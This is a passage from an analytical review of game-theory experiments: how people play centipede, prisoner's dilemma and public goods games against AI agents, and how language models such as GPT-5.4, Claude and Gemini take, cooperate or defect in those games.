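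Their explanation starts from a player who chooses at random. If that player has three turns and decides separately at each, they take at the first turn half the time. If they instead pick one of four plans (take at the first, second or third turn, or never), they take at the first turn only a quarter of the time. Anyone who expects to meet players who pick plans this way should therefore wait longer, and so should anyone who expects to meet people who expect this. The finding matters for comparisons with language models because experimenters usually ask the model about each step separately. Among people, asking this way changes little.

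### The prisoner's dilemma with a known end

The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma poses the same problem, and people have played it in laboratories for over half a century. The early experiments gave conflicting results on whether players learn to defect. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel pooled the data from these experiments and added a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). How much people cooperated at the start depended on the payoffs and the number of rounds, neither of which should matter if they reasoned by backward induction.

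Embrey and colleagues explain much of this with a threshold like the 1/19 for the ten-round game in the previous section. The threshold is how likely the partner must be to cooperate until betrayed, rather than defect throughout, for cooperation to be worthwhile. Their version leaves out the planned defection in the last round. With the same payoffs, it is 1/17 for ten rounds and 1/7 for five. People cooperated more at first when the threshold was lower.

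With practice, the players converged on a simple plan of cooperating until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and defecting from then on. That round moved earlier from one game to the next, so endgame defection does spread backwards, as the theory implies, but slowly. Beginners cooperate until near the end, much like the players in the model of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, and defect sooner only with experience. The fair-end players instead passed more in their second round, but they had only two rounds in which to learn, and their game ended with a worthwhile payoff.

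### A guessing game against language models

None of these players faced a machine, and how people treat one may depend on whether they think of it as a chess player. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with real money. Their 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. A player who thinks the others choose at random, with an average of 50, should choose about 33, and one who expects the others to do that should choose about 22. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*, in which a player at each level assumes that the others think one step less. Repeating the reasoning leads to zero, the game's equilibrium.

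The students played once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average. The students whom Barak and Costa-Gomes identified as strong reasoners were more likely than the rest to choose zero against the models.

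The order of the tasks weakens the result somewhat. Every student played against people first, and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. The room for learning was greatest in the one session that began with the game against people. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros, from 6 to 17 per cent, holds up better but is only marginally significant.

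Eleven students chose zero against the models, and Barak and Costa-Gomes asked them why. Six said that a language model could reason its way to zero. Four said that the models would cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. Both expectations were wrong, as ChatGPT and Claude, in versions that were already old when the students played in April 2024, each chose 50. Zero still won, since any number below 50 would have beaten the two models.

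The players in this game all choose at once, so nobody can build up trust, respond to a betrayal or learn anything from a pass. The game does measure how many steps of reasoning people expect from an opponent, which is also what the layers of knowledge in Aumann's theorem are about. But it has a serious limitation as a guide to sequential games, because a student will choose zero whether they expect the models to reason perfectly or to cooperate. In the centipede game, A should take at step 1 if A thinks that B reasons perfectly and expects B to think the same of A, but should pass if A thinks that B will cooperate. The lower numbers that people choose against language models therefore do not imply that they would take earlier against them.

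### When an AI decides for the other side

Unlike delegated agents, the models in the guessing game were not playing on anyone's behalf. The largest experiment on how people respond to delegated agents is *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), with 3,552 participants. People played several two-player games, and in some of them ChatGPT took over the partner's decision. When people knew this, they were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and they coordinated less well. Dvorak and colleagues observed no such reaction when people were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Participants were also poor at telling ChatGPT's decisions from a person's.

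Expectations about an AI player can explain lower trust but not lower trustworthiness. A trustor may invest less because they expect ChatGPT to keep the money. A trustee moves second, after the money has arrived, so they have nothing left to predict. If they return less because ChatGPT decided the investment, they seem to feel less obliged, even though a person's earnings are at stake.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Psychologists call this shortfall in cooperation a *machine penalty*. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran in 2019, people cooperated more with software players than with other people, but this difference disappeared as soon as they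 learned that they were playing against software.

An AI can affect cooperation even if it makes no decisions. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) divided 241 participants from Bonn's laboratory pool into three conditions. The main comparison is between two conditions in which participants could not use AI themselves. In one, they knew that nobody in their group could use it, and in the other, they knew that some members might consult an AI before deciding.

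The participants first played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common account, where every token paid 0.4 coins to each member. Each token kept paid its owner one coin, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. People gave 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might be using it, a fall of 22 per cent. Atella-Suri and Kube report 29 per cent because they divide the difference by the lower figure. With about 80 people in each condition, the difference is only just statistically significant at the usual level.

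In their other game, a coordination game, each player chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project, which paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour put in by whoever contributed the fewest. If the others all put in the same number of hours, a player does best to match them, so any common number from 0 to 20 is an equilibrium. The researchers had predicted that people would put in more if others might use AI, because they expected an AI adviser to point out that everyone earns the most at 20 hours. Participants put in less, 10.4 hours rather than 12.6. They always played this game second and with the same group, so some of the pessimism may have carried over from the public goods game.

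Atella-Suri and Kube found that people in the coordination game expected less effort from others when AI was a possibility. In the public goods game, by contrast, their predictions of what others would give hardly changed (7.8 tokens against 7.3), but their estimate of what others would consider appropriate fell from 8.6 tokens to 6.6. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. This looks more like a weakened norm than a forecast of selfish play. About three quarters of the participants in each condition were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, but those who knew that others might use AI responded less strongly to what the others gave.

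Their uncertainty about AI advice was reasonable. When the researchers asked two chatbots how to play the public goods game, 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised giving nothing in 95 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast advised giving everything in 54.

### What people consider appropriate

Norms can also be measured directly. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked participants to rate how socially appropriate an action is, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and paid them a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. This rewards people for reporting what they think others believe.

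In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in each of eleven ways between a person who decides and a person who has no say. For half of the participants, the decider had handed the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model made them, including the equal split, whose rating fell by about 0.2. Ratings fell more for splits that favoured the model's principal than for those that favoured the other person. So people give a model less licence to be selfish than they give its principal, and less credit for being fair.

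The second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, was about rejecting offers in the ultimatum game. Participants thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. This matters for delegated agents, which may likewise break off a trade after a poor offer. Participants also found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but only when the offer was more than half of the money, not when it was one of the low offers that responders usually reject. Unfairness to the responder therefore cannot explain the result. Perhaps participants thought that rejecting a model's generous offer would not insult anyone.

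These opinions concern single choices, and people do not always act on the norms they report. But the opinions are consistent with the lower trustworthiness that Dvorak and colleagues observed, because a person who thinks an agent deserves less credit for a fair offer has less reason to repay it.

### A partner that talks

Results differ when people can talk to the AI. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. 180 of them knowingly played against OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, and the other 54 played against one another. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 30 each for mutual cooperation (R), 17 each for mutual defection (P) and 0 for cooperating against a defector (S).

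| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 69% |

Without chat, participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds, and an estimated 40 per cent of them followed a strategy of always defecting. That strategy scored poorly against GPT-5.2, which almost always opened with cooperation and then mostly copied the participant's last move. Against such a partner, a constant defector earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, or 105 points in an average game, while a cooperator earns 150. Participants could not have known this at the start, but they seem to have learned some of it, because joint cooperation rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to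 52 per cent in the last three. When cooperation broke down in these games, the participant had nearly always defected first.

One conversation before the game raised participants' cooperation to 84 per cent, and talking before every round added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. That gap was only marginally significant and had faded by the last three games, so the cautious conclusion is that there was no machine penalty, meaning people did not cooperate less with the AI than with a person.

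People also seem to have played differently against the two kinds of partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of players copied their partner's last move when playing another person, making this the most common strategy. Against GPT-5.2, they estimate that nobody did this and that 40 per cent cooperated whatever happened. These estimates are weak evidence that people trusted GPT-5.2 that much, because a player who copies a partner and one who always cooperates behave identically until someone defects, and with chat fewer than one round in six came after a defection. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

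Nobody played against a person without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether the 49 per cent is low because the partner was a machine or because nobody could talk. The researchers also ran the two conditions with AI chat at Lancaster and the other two at Birmingham. They consider the student populations comparable, but the effect of chat cannot be strictly separated from that of the laboratory. The players never knew which round would be the last, so the results do not show whether a conversation would keep the same people cooperating in a game with a fixed end.

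### Rational, cooperative or neither?

Bigoni et al. (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*, registered an experiment that would answer this question for the centipede game. They planned for 1,360 participants in six treatments. Under either standard or equalised payoffs, participants play against other people, move first against an algorithm or move second against one. They can revise their strategy on each of five consecutive days, scheduled for 15 to 19 December 2025, and they also report what they expect their opponents to do. The main measure is how much of the largest possible total the two sides earn. The experiment is under way or complete, but the registry entry, last updated on 26 December 2025, lists no results and does not specify whether the algorithm is a language model.

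Until there are results, the evidence comes from other games, and it does not support the idea that people share one settled belief about AI players. Some people expect a perfect reasoner. They were a small minority in the guessing game, with strong reasoners prominent among them, and they are the people most likely to take at step 1 against an agent. Others expect cooperation, and most people acted as though they did after a few minutes of chat with GPT-5.2. Without chat, half of the participants' choices were defections, even though the partner would have rewarded cooperation. This fits neither belief and is closer to the caution of someone who does not know what the other side will do.

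Much of what looks like distrust may not be a belief about what the other player will do. The trustees who returned less when ChatGPT had made the investment knew what it had done, and the Bonn participants gave less although they expected nearly the same from the others. If this carries over to the fair-end centipede game, we should see it at step 6, where a person playing B against an agent can give up 40 points so that the agent's principal gets 80 more. Almost nine in ten of the people who reached that step against another person gave up the points. The share could be lower when the points go to an agent's principal, even if B thinks the agent has played fairly throughout.

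## Do language models take early in the centipede game?

Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave the running example to eight language models and found that some usually took when they had the chance, while at least one passed all the way to the equal split. How often a model took depended more on the model than on how the game could end, whereas people passed far more often when it could end in an equal split.

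Four of the models came from OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The others were Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Gemma-4-31B from Google, and Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba. The number before the B in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each model played both versions under both prompts, as a participant and as an expert predicting what a participant would do, and the researchers averaged its probabilities of taking across nine runs.

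### Which models took, and when

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B came closest to the backward-induction solution, taking almost with certainty at most of the six steps. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B were less consistent. Their probability of taking dropped at step 4 in both versions of the game and at step 6 in the fair-end version, so they tended to cooperate more as Player B than as Player A. GPT-5.1 passed at every step of the fair-end version, and in the zero-end version its probability of taking rose sharply only in the second half. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took with certainty from step 3 on.

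If a manufacturer's agent runs on GPT-5.1 and a retailer's on GPT-5.4, and both play the fair-end game as they did in the experiment, the manufacturer gets at most 40 points. This is because GPT-5.4 ends the game by step 3 as player A and by step 4 as player B. If both agents ran on GPT-5.1, each firm would get 140 points.

Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected GPT-5.1 for sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. They did not test this, and the prompt includes no user for a model to please.

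At step 6 of the fair-end game, where B's choice depends only on what B wants, GPT-5.1 chose the equal split, like most people who got that far, while GPT-5.4 took the 180.

At earlier steps, a model can take out of distrust or greed. Under the expert prompt, models predicted much the same choices for a human participant as they made themselves. A model that took at most steps therefore also predicted that people would, which is wrong for the first steps of the zero-end game and for every step of the fair-end game. A player who believes this prediction is right to take. The mistake may therefore be in the model's predictions about people rather than in its goals, although the change of role in the prompt may also have had little effect on the output.

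### Against people and against a coin

Saponara and colleagues compared the models with people by taking the difference at each of the six steps between a model's probability of taking and the share of people who took there, then averaging the differences. The models were off by 0.32 on average in the zero-end game and by 0.46 in the fair-end game. These errors are large, since a player who tossed a coin at every step would be off by only about 0.16 and 0.30, based on the results that Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues report for people.

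Some of this gap arises from comparing one player with a population. A model that gets the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time, like a single participant copied 160 times. About one game in five between people ended at step 1, so taking there is not unusual for a person, but a group in which everyone does it is very different from the human sample.

The measure also gives every step equal weight, however rarely play reaches it. By the same calculation, a player who always passes in the fair-end game, as GPT-5.1 did, is off by about 0.2 and so scores better than the coin. But two such players would reach the equal split every time, while only a quarter of the human pairs did.

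### Giving a model someone's social preferences

The six decisions that people made before the centipede game are the standard test of *social value orientation*, the weight a person gives to someone else's gains relative to their own. Each decision is a choice from a list of nine ways of dividing points between oneself and a stranger. One list runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the stranger to the reverse, with 75 each in the middle. The score is an angle:

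SVO = arctan((average given to the stranger − 50) / (average kept − 50))

A person who always keeps as much as possible, and gives the stranger the most when this doesn't reduce their own share, scores about 8 degrees. A person who always chooses the largest total, and favours themselves when the totals are practically equal, scores about 37 degrees. The cutoff between individualists and prosocial people is 22.45 degrees. Both 8 and 37 were common scores in the human sample.

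In a step they call conditioning, Saponara and colleagues then assigned these preferences to the models. The prompt listed one participant's six choices as the model's own and included the score, its label and the instruction that the model "must act accordingly". They did this for each of the 56 different sets of choices in the human sample, then averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to the sets that more people had chosen. A precedent with human players is *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Pulford, Krockow and colleagues, 2016), in which people played 20 rounds for money with a new anonymous partner each time.

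Conditioning reduced the average error from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The best fits, with errors of about 0.1, came from Qwen3.5-27B predicting other people's choices in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini playing as a participant in the fair-end game. The coin was still closer to human play than the other six models in the zero-end game. In the fair-end game, every model beat the coin except Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, the three that took on most steps without conditioning.

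The researchers also fitted a curve for each step relating the assigned score to the probability of taking, across all eight models and both kinds of prompt. The table gives each curve's value at scores of 8 and 37 degrees, next to the share of people who took when play reached that step.

| Step | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Zero-end, people | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° | Fair-end, people |
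|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 20% | 26% | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 32% | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 48% | 70% | 35% | 19% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 57% | 54% | 39% | 21% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 58% | 75% | 44% | 26% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 80% | 54% | 33% | 11% |

A more prosocial score lowers the probability of taking at every step but one. The exception is step 6 of the zero-end game, where passing destroys 240 points and helps nobody. When assigned human preferences, the models as a group took at step 1 about as often as people did. They differed from people at later steps, especially in the fair-end game, where even the prosocial profile took about twice as often as people at steps 3 to 5 and three times as often at step 6.

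The averaging partly explains the poor fit at late steps. Saponara and colleagues gave the 56 profiles the same weights at every step, but a person who moves at step 5 has already passed at steps 1 and 3, so selfish people are rarer at that point than in the whole sample. The fixed weights therefore put too many selfish players at the end of the game. The prosocial profile on its own also took too often, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

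The prompt nearly instructs the model to behave in line with the score, so the result is evidence that models can turn a stated attitude into moves, but not that they have such attitudes by default. When the researchers gave the models the six lists without assigning any preferences, the average score changed with the order of the options and with whether the model chose for itself or predicted someone else's choice. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when choosing for itself and as prosocial when predicting. The scores also had no detectable relation to how the models played the centipede game, so a principal could not have used this test to choose an agent.

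### Did the models understand the game?

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the six-question comprehension test that the human participants took. Five models had a probability above 97 per cent of answering all six questions correctly. For GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, the probability was below 23 per cent.

GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano almost always failed the fourth question, which asks how many points B receives if B passes at step 2 and A then takes. The answer is 30, which B must compare with the 60 points on offer at step 2, so a model that cannot work it out cannot reason backwards from A's next move. Two of the three models that took at most of the steps therefore did so without reliably understanding the payoffs. Only the third, Gemma-4-31B, passed the test.

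GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B misread the game and still took, but confusion seems to have the opposite effect on people. *Representation Effects in the Centipede Game* reports a laboratory experiment in which people passed for longer when the payoffs were harder to read.

The strategy method is a smaller problem here than in most games. Play reaches step 4 only if the players have passed three times in total, so the history in the prompt is the only one that live play could have produced. A deployed agent would also see its own earlier reasoning and any messages from the other player, which the experiment leaves out.

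### Models that reason first

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including centipede games of six and ten steps. The models could write out their thoughts before choosing. Affonso also compared three pairs in which only one member reasons at length: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its reasoning mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its own, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

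Affonso measures how often a model takes in the centipede game when theory prescribes it. The paper reports this only within a combined score for strategic depth, which also covers guessing games and a money-request game, so it gives no separate centipede result for any model. The reasoning model scored higher on strategic depth in all three pairs, and Affonso attributes this to both the guessing games and the centipede game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare models with people, cites a similar finding for the ultimatum game, in which agents that reasoned better played closer to the theoretical solution and less like people.

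An agent that reasons before it moves may therefore take earlier than the eight models that had to answer immediately, but this would not necessarily benefit its principal. Affonso's measure counts taking at step 1 as correct, yet against the people who played the zero-end game, player A would have earned more than twice as much on average by passing once. A model that reasoned about both its opponent and the payoffs could well decide to pass, which would lower its score for strategic depth.

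The two studies seem to disagree about how much models differ. Affonso groups the centipede game with auctions and guessing games and reports that models' choices vary less across this group than across games of cooperation. Saponara and colleagues found that play in the centipede game ranged from almost constant taking to constant passing. Both findings may be correct, because the average variation across a group of games can be low even when the variation in one of them is high. Neither study includes models newer than the GPT-5.4 generation.

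### Induction or a remembered answer?

A model can take early by working backwards from step 6. It can also have learned the answer, because the centipede game is a standard puzzle in game theory courses and its usual solution must appear many times in the training text. The neutral labels for the moves do not rule this out, because the prompt described a "one-shot, complete-information, two-player, six-move sequential task", which is textbook language. A model that had learned to associate such descriptions with stopping at once could take early without any calculation.

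Some of the results fit neither explanation. Backward induction and the textbook answer both prescribe taking at steps 1 and 2 as well as at step 3, but GPT-5.4 did not become certain to take until step 3. If it usually passed before that, its play resembled a plan to stay in for a while and get out before the other player does, which was the plan that earned A the most against people in the zero-end game. Neither explanation accounts for the drop at step 4 in GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B, where B gets 120 points by taking and only 50 if it passes and A takes next.

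Memory is a more likely explanation than induction for two of the three models that took at most of the steps, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, because they could not reliably read off the payoffs that induction needs. If they were relying on memory, they had learned the theory but not the experimental findings about people, which would have led them to predict passes at the early steps instead of takes.

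Gemma-4-31B understood the rules, so its play is compatible with either backward reasoning or a memorised answer. The two versions of the game cannot distinguish these explanations, because B does better by taking at step 6 in both. Raising the final split from 140 points each to 200 could distinguish them. B would then pass at step 6, since 200 is more than 180, and A would pass at step 5 for the same reason, and so on back to step 1. A selfish player who reasons backwards would therefore switch from taking at every step to passing at every step, while a model with a memorised answer would still take, because the game would look almost the same.

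## When do AI agents defect in repeated games, and does a known end matter?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, play continues after a defection, unlike in the centipede game, so researchers can observe whether an agent retaliates, forgives, or cooperates until the last round and then defects. Experiments with language models suggest that early defection depends mostly on the model and its partner's behaviour. Telling models which round is last strongly affects some of them, but nearly all of the visible effect is in that round.

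The most detailed evidence comes from Affonso, whose 38 games included ten about cooperation. Four of these were prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and three were public goods games. The others included a commons dilemma, in which players harvest a shared resource that collapses if together they take too much. Before every choice, the prompt gave the model the payoffs in words, the full history, the total number of rounds and the current round number. Affonso used no system prompt, so the results describe default behaviour.

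Sixteen of the 25 models, most of them small and cheap, played against one another, themselves and fixed strategies, with five games for each pairing. The other nine, larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one game for each pairing. The prisoner's dilemma had thirteen fixed strategies, including one that always cooperated and one that always defected. *Tit-for-tat* cooperated first and then copied its partner's last move, and *grim trigger* cooperated until its partner defected once and then always defected.

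### The last round

The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated in selected rounds of the ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 62% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 66% | 61% | 32% |
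| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 50% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 32% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso distinguishes three types of model. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still cooperate in most final rounds. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate in more than half of the games up to round 9 and then defect in every game. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, defect from the start.

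The types do not match the developers as neatly as Affonso's summary suggests. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, stops cooperating in the last round, just as Gemini 3 Pro does. Gemini 3.1 Pro also defects in every final round, but it is already defecting in most games by then, so "cooperates until the end" describes it poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate falls from 61 to 32 per cent in the last round, which fits none of the three types.

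Backward induction predicts defection in every round, and only the unconditional defectors come close to that. Gemini 3 Pro defects in round 10, the last round, which is the first step of the argument. Its defection rate does not change between rounds 8 and 9, so there is no sign that it took the next step, defecting in round 9 as well.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger do not change their play as the end approaches, so the best time to defect against them is the last round. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who meets tit-for-tat earns 32 points by defecting only in round 10, but 30 by defecting from round 9 on, the same as by cooperating throughout.

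Affonso instead compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative one until late in the game. Gemini's explanations fit this reading, because "trust" and "reputation" are frequent until round 9 and give way to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. But in the reputation model, both players know that the other may stop cooperating early. Gemini 3 Pro never played against another large model that might have defected in round 9, so nobody knows whether it would have defected in round 8 against such an opponent.

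### Do some models value cooperation for its own sake?

According to Affonso, cooperation in the final round suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", meaning something they pursue even when it does not benefit them. The models cite fairness and mutual benefit when explaining their choices in the last round, as they do in earlier ones. Affonso concedes that the design cannot rule out the possibility that the models simply do not apply backward induction to such decisions.

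Claude Opus 4.6's 57 per cent cooperation rate in round 10 is weak evidence for either explanation, because it averages over very different partners. Across all rounds after the first, the model cooperated 93 per cent of the time if its partner had just cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time if its partner had just defected. At these rates, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round 9. That share is plausible, since partners cooperated in 72 per cent of the first nine rounds and the model's own cooperation fell over that period. The model may therefore be responding to its partner's previous move in the last round just as it does in earlier rounds.

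The change from round 9 to round 10 therefore measures a model's response to the end better than its level in round 10 does. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no change, Opus 4.5 falls by 8 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 29, so at least one Claude model takes account of the last round in some games.

The clearest support for the terminal-value reading comes from the standard prisoner's dilemma, where the large Claude models cooperated in every round with the opponent that always cooperates. In the last round they gave up 2 points so that the partner would get 3 instead of 0. An agent that cares about its partner's points would do this, but so would one that copies its partner's last move and ignores the round number. The sample is also small, because each large model played each opponent only once in each game, giving ten choices per model.

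Pooling results from different games adds another difficulty. In the commons dilemma, two players share a resource of 100 units. Each can harvest up to 50, and both get nothing if they take more than 70 in total. If one player takes 35, a selfish opponent does best by also taking 35, even in the last round. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction therefore does not predict that restraint will collapse, so restraint in the final round of this game is not evidence of a value that overrides self-interest.

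Affonso compares the 57 per cent with the 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds in which people cooperate in such games. But those people played against other people, many of whom had begun to defect before the end, whereas several of the model's fixed opponents would have kept cooperating as long as the model did.

A better test would be to remind the model in round 10 that the partner can no longer respond. If it had overlooked the end, it should then defect, and if it values cooperation or fairness for its own sake, it should keep cooperating. Either way, the principal loses little in a single game, because an agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat in all ten rounds earns 30 of a possible 32 points. The principal loses more if the other side's agent takes advantage of the known end and defects in the last round. That loss is 3 points, and it would be larger in a trade with a large final instalment.

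### How the partner changes the result

A model's overall cooperation rate depends on whom it plays, so Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. These are the rates for ten of the models.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
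| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 34% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1.0% |

Most of these models are conditional cooperators to some degree. They nearly always defect after their partner defects, so much of the "early defection" in the pooled rates is retaliation. GPT-5 Nano, however, defects whatever its partner does. Llama-3.3-70B cooperates slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner gains nothing by cooperating with it.

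Affonso calls the Claude models "strict reciprocators", which forgive occasionally, and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", which do not. This distinction is shaky for the large models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, a difference of three choices. GPT-4.1, at 1.5 per cent, meets Affonso's criteria for a grudge-holder but is listed among the strict reciprocators. A low cooperation rate after defections also does not show that a model holds a grudge, since tit-for-tat defects after every defection too. Grim trigger differs from tit-for-tat because it keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation, and the two rates do not isolate that case.

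Defecting in the last round also lowers the rate at which the exploiters reciprocate cooperation. A model that always reciprocated except in round 10 would score about 89 per cent, because one in nine of its opportunities falls in that round. Without the last round, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rises from 78 per cent to about 87, and its gap with Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from 15 points to roughly 6, so the two models treat a cooperative partner much alike in the earlier rounds.

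Partners also explain part of the gap between large and small models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40 per cent of its choices and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72 per cent, and Affonso suggests that more capable models cooperate more. But Haiku played in the tournament with other small models, where its partners cooperated half the time, while Opus's partners cooperated 72 per cent of the time. With partners like those of Opus, Haiku's two conditional rates would give about 51 per cent cooperation from round 2 on instead of 37 per cent, against 68 per cent for Opus, which accounts for a little under half of the gap. This may overstate the effect of which partners each model happened to face, because some of Opus's opponents cooperated more in response to Opus's own cooperation.

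### From one model to its successor

The differences between models persist when the partners are the same. Among the small models in the full tournament, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 for GPT-5 Mini. Google's models moved in the opposite direction, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57 for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso warns that a company that replaced a purchasing agent based on GPT-4o Mini with one based on GPT-5 Mini would encounter a model that defects 33 times as often. That cannot be right, since GPT-4o Mini already defected in half of its choices. Defection rose from 50 to 94 per cent, which is less than double, while cooperation fell to about an eighth of its earlier level. (The factor of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which is a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini.)

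Cooperation by OpenAI's larger models fell and then rose again, from 54 per cent of choices for GPT-4.1 to 23 per cent for GPT-5.3 and 48 per cent for GPT-5.4. All three faced the same fixed opponents, and both changes are larger than the statistical uncertainty. GPT-5.4 took with certainty from step 3 of the centipede game, but here it repaid cooperation about two times in three. A principal therefore cannot infer an agent's play from an earlier version of the model, or safely infer it from how the same model plays another game.

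### A chance of ending instead of a last round

Affonso's prompts always stated the total number of rounds, so the experiment cannot show what the same models would have done without a known end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead told the models the probability that the match would end after each round, which they set at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. With no announced last round, the incentive to defect depends on how much a player could lose in future rounds.

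The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a tit-for-tat partner, always cooperating earns 30 points on average if the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and always defecting earns 14. At 25 per cent the figures are 12 and 8, and at 75 per cent they are 4 and 5.3. A selfish player who expects such a partner should therefore cooperate in the first two conditions and defect in the third.

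The models entered tournaments alongside ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that chose at random. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The models were prompted to maximise their total score.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
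| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |

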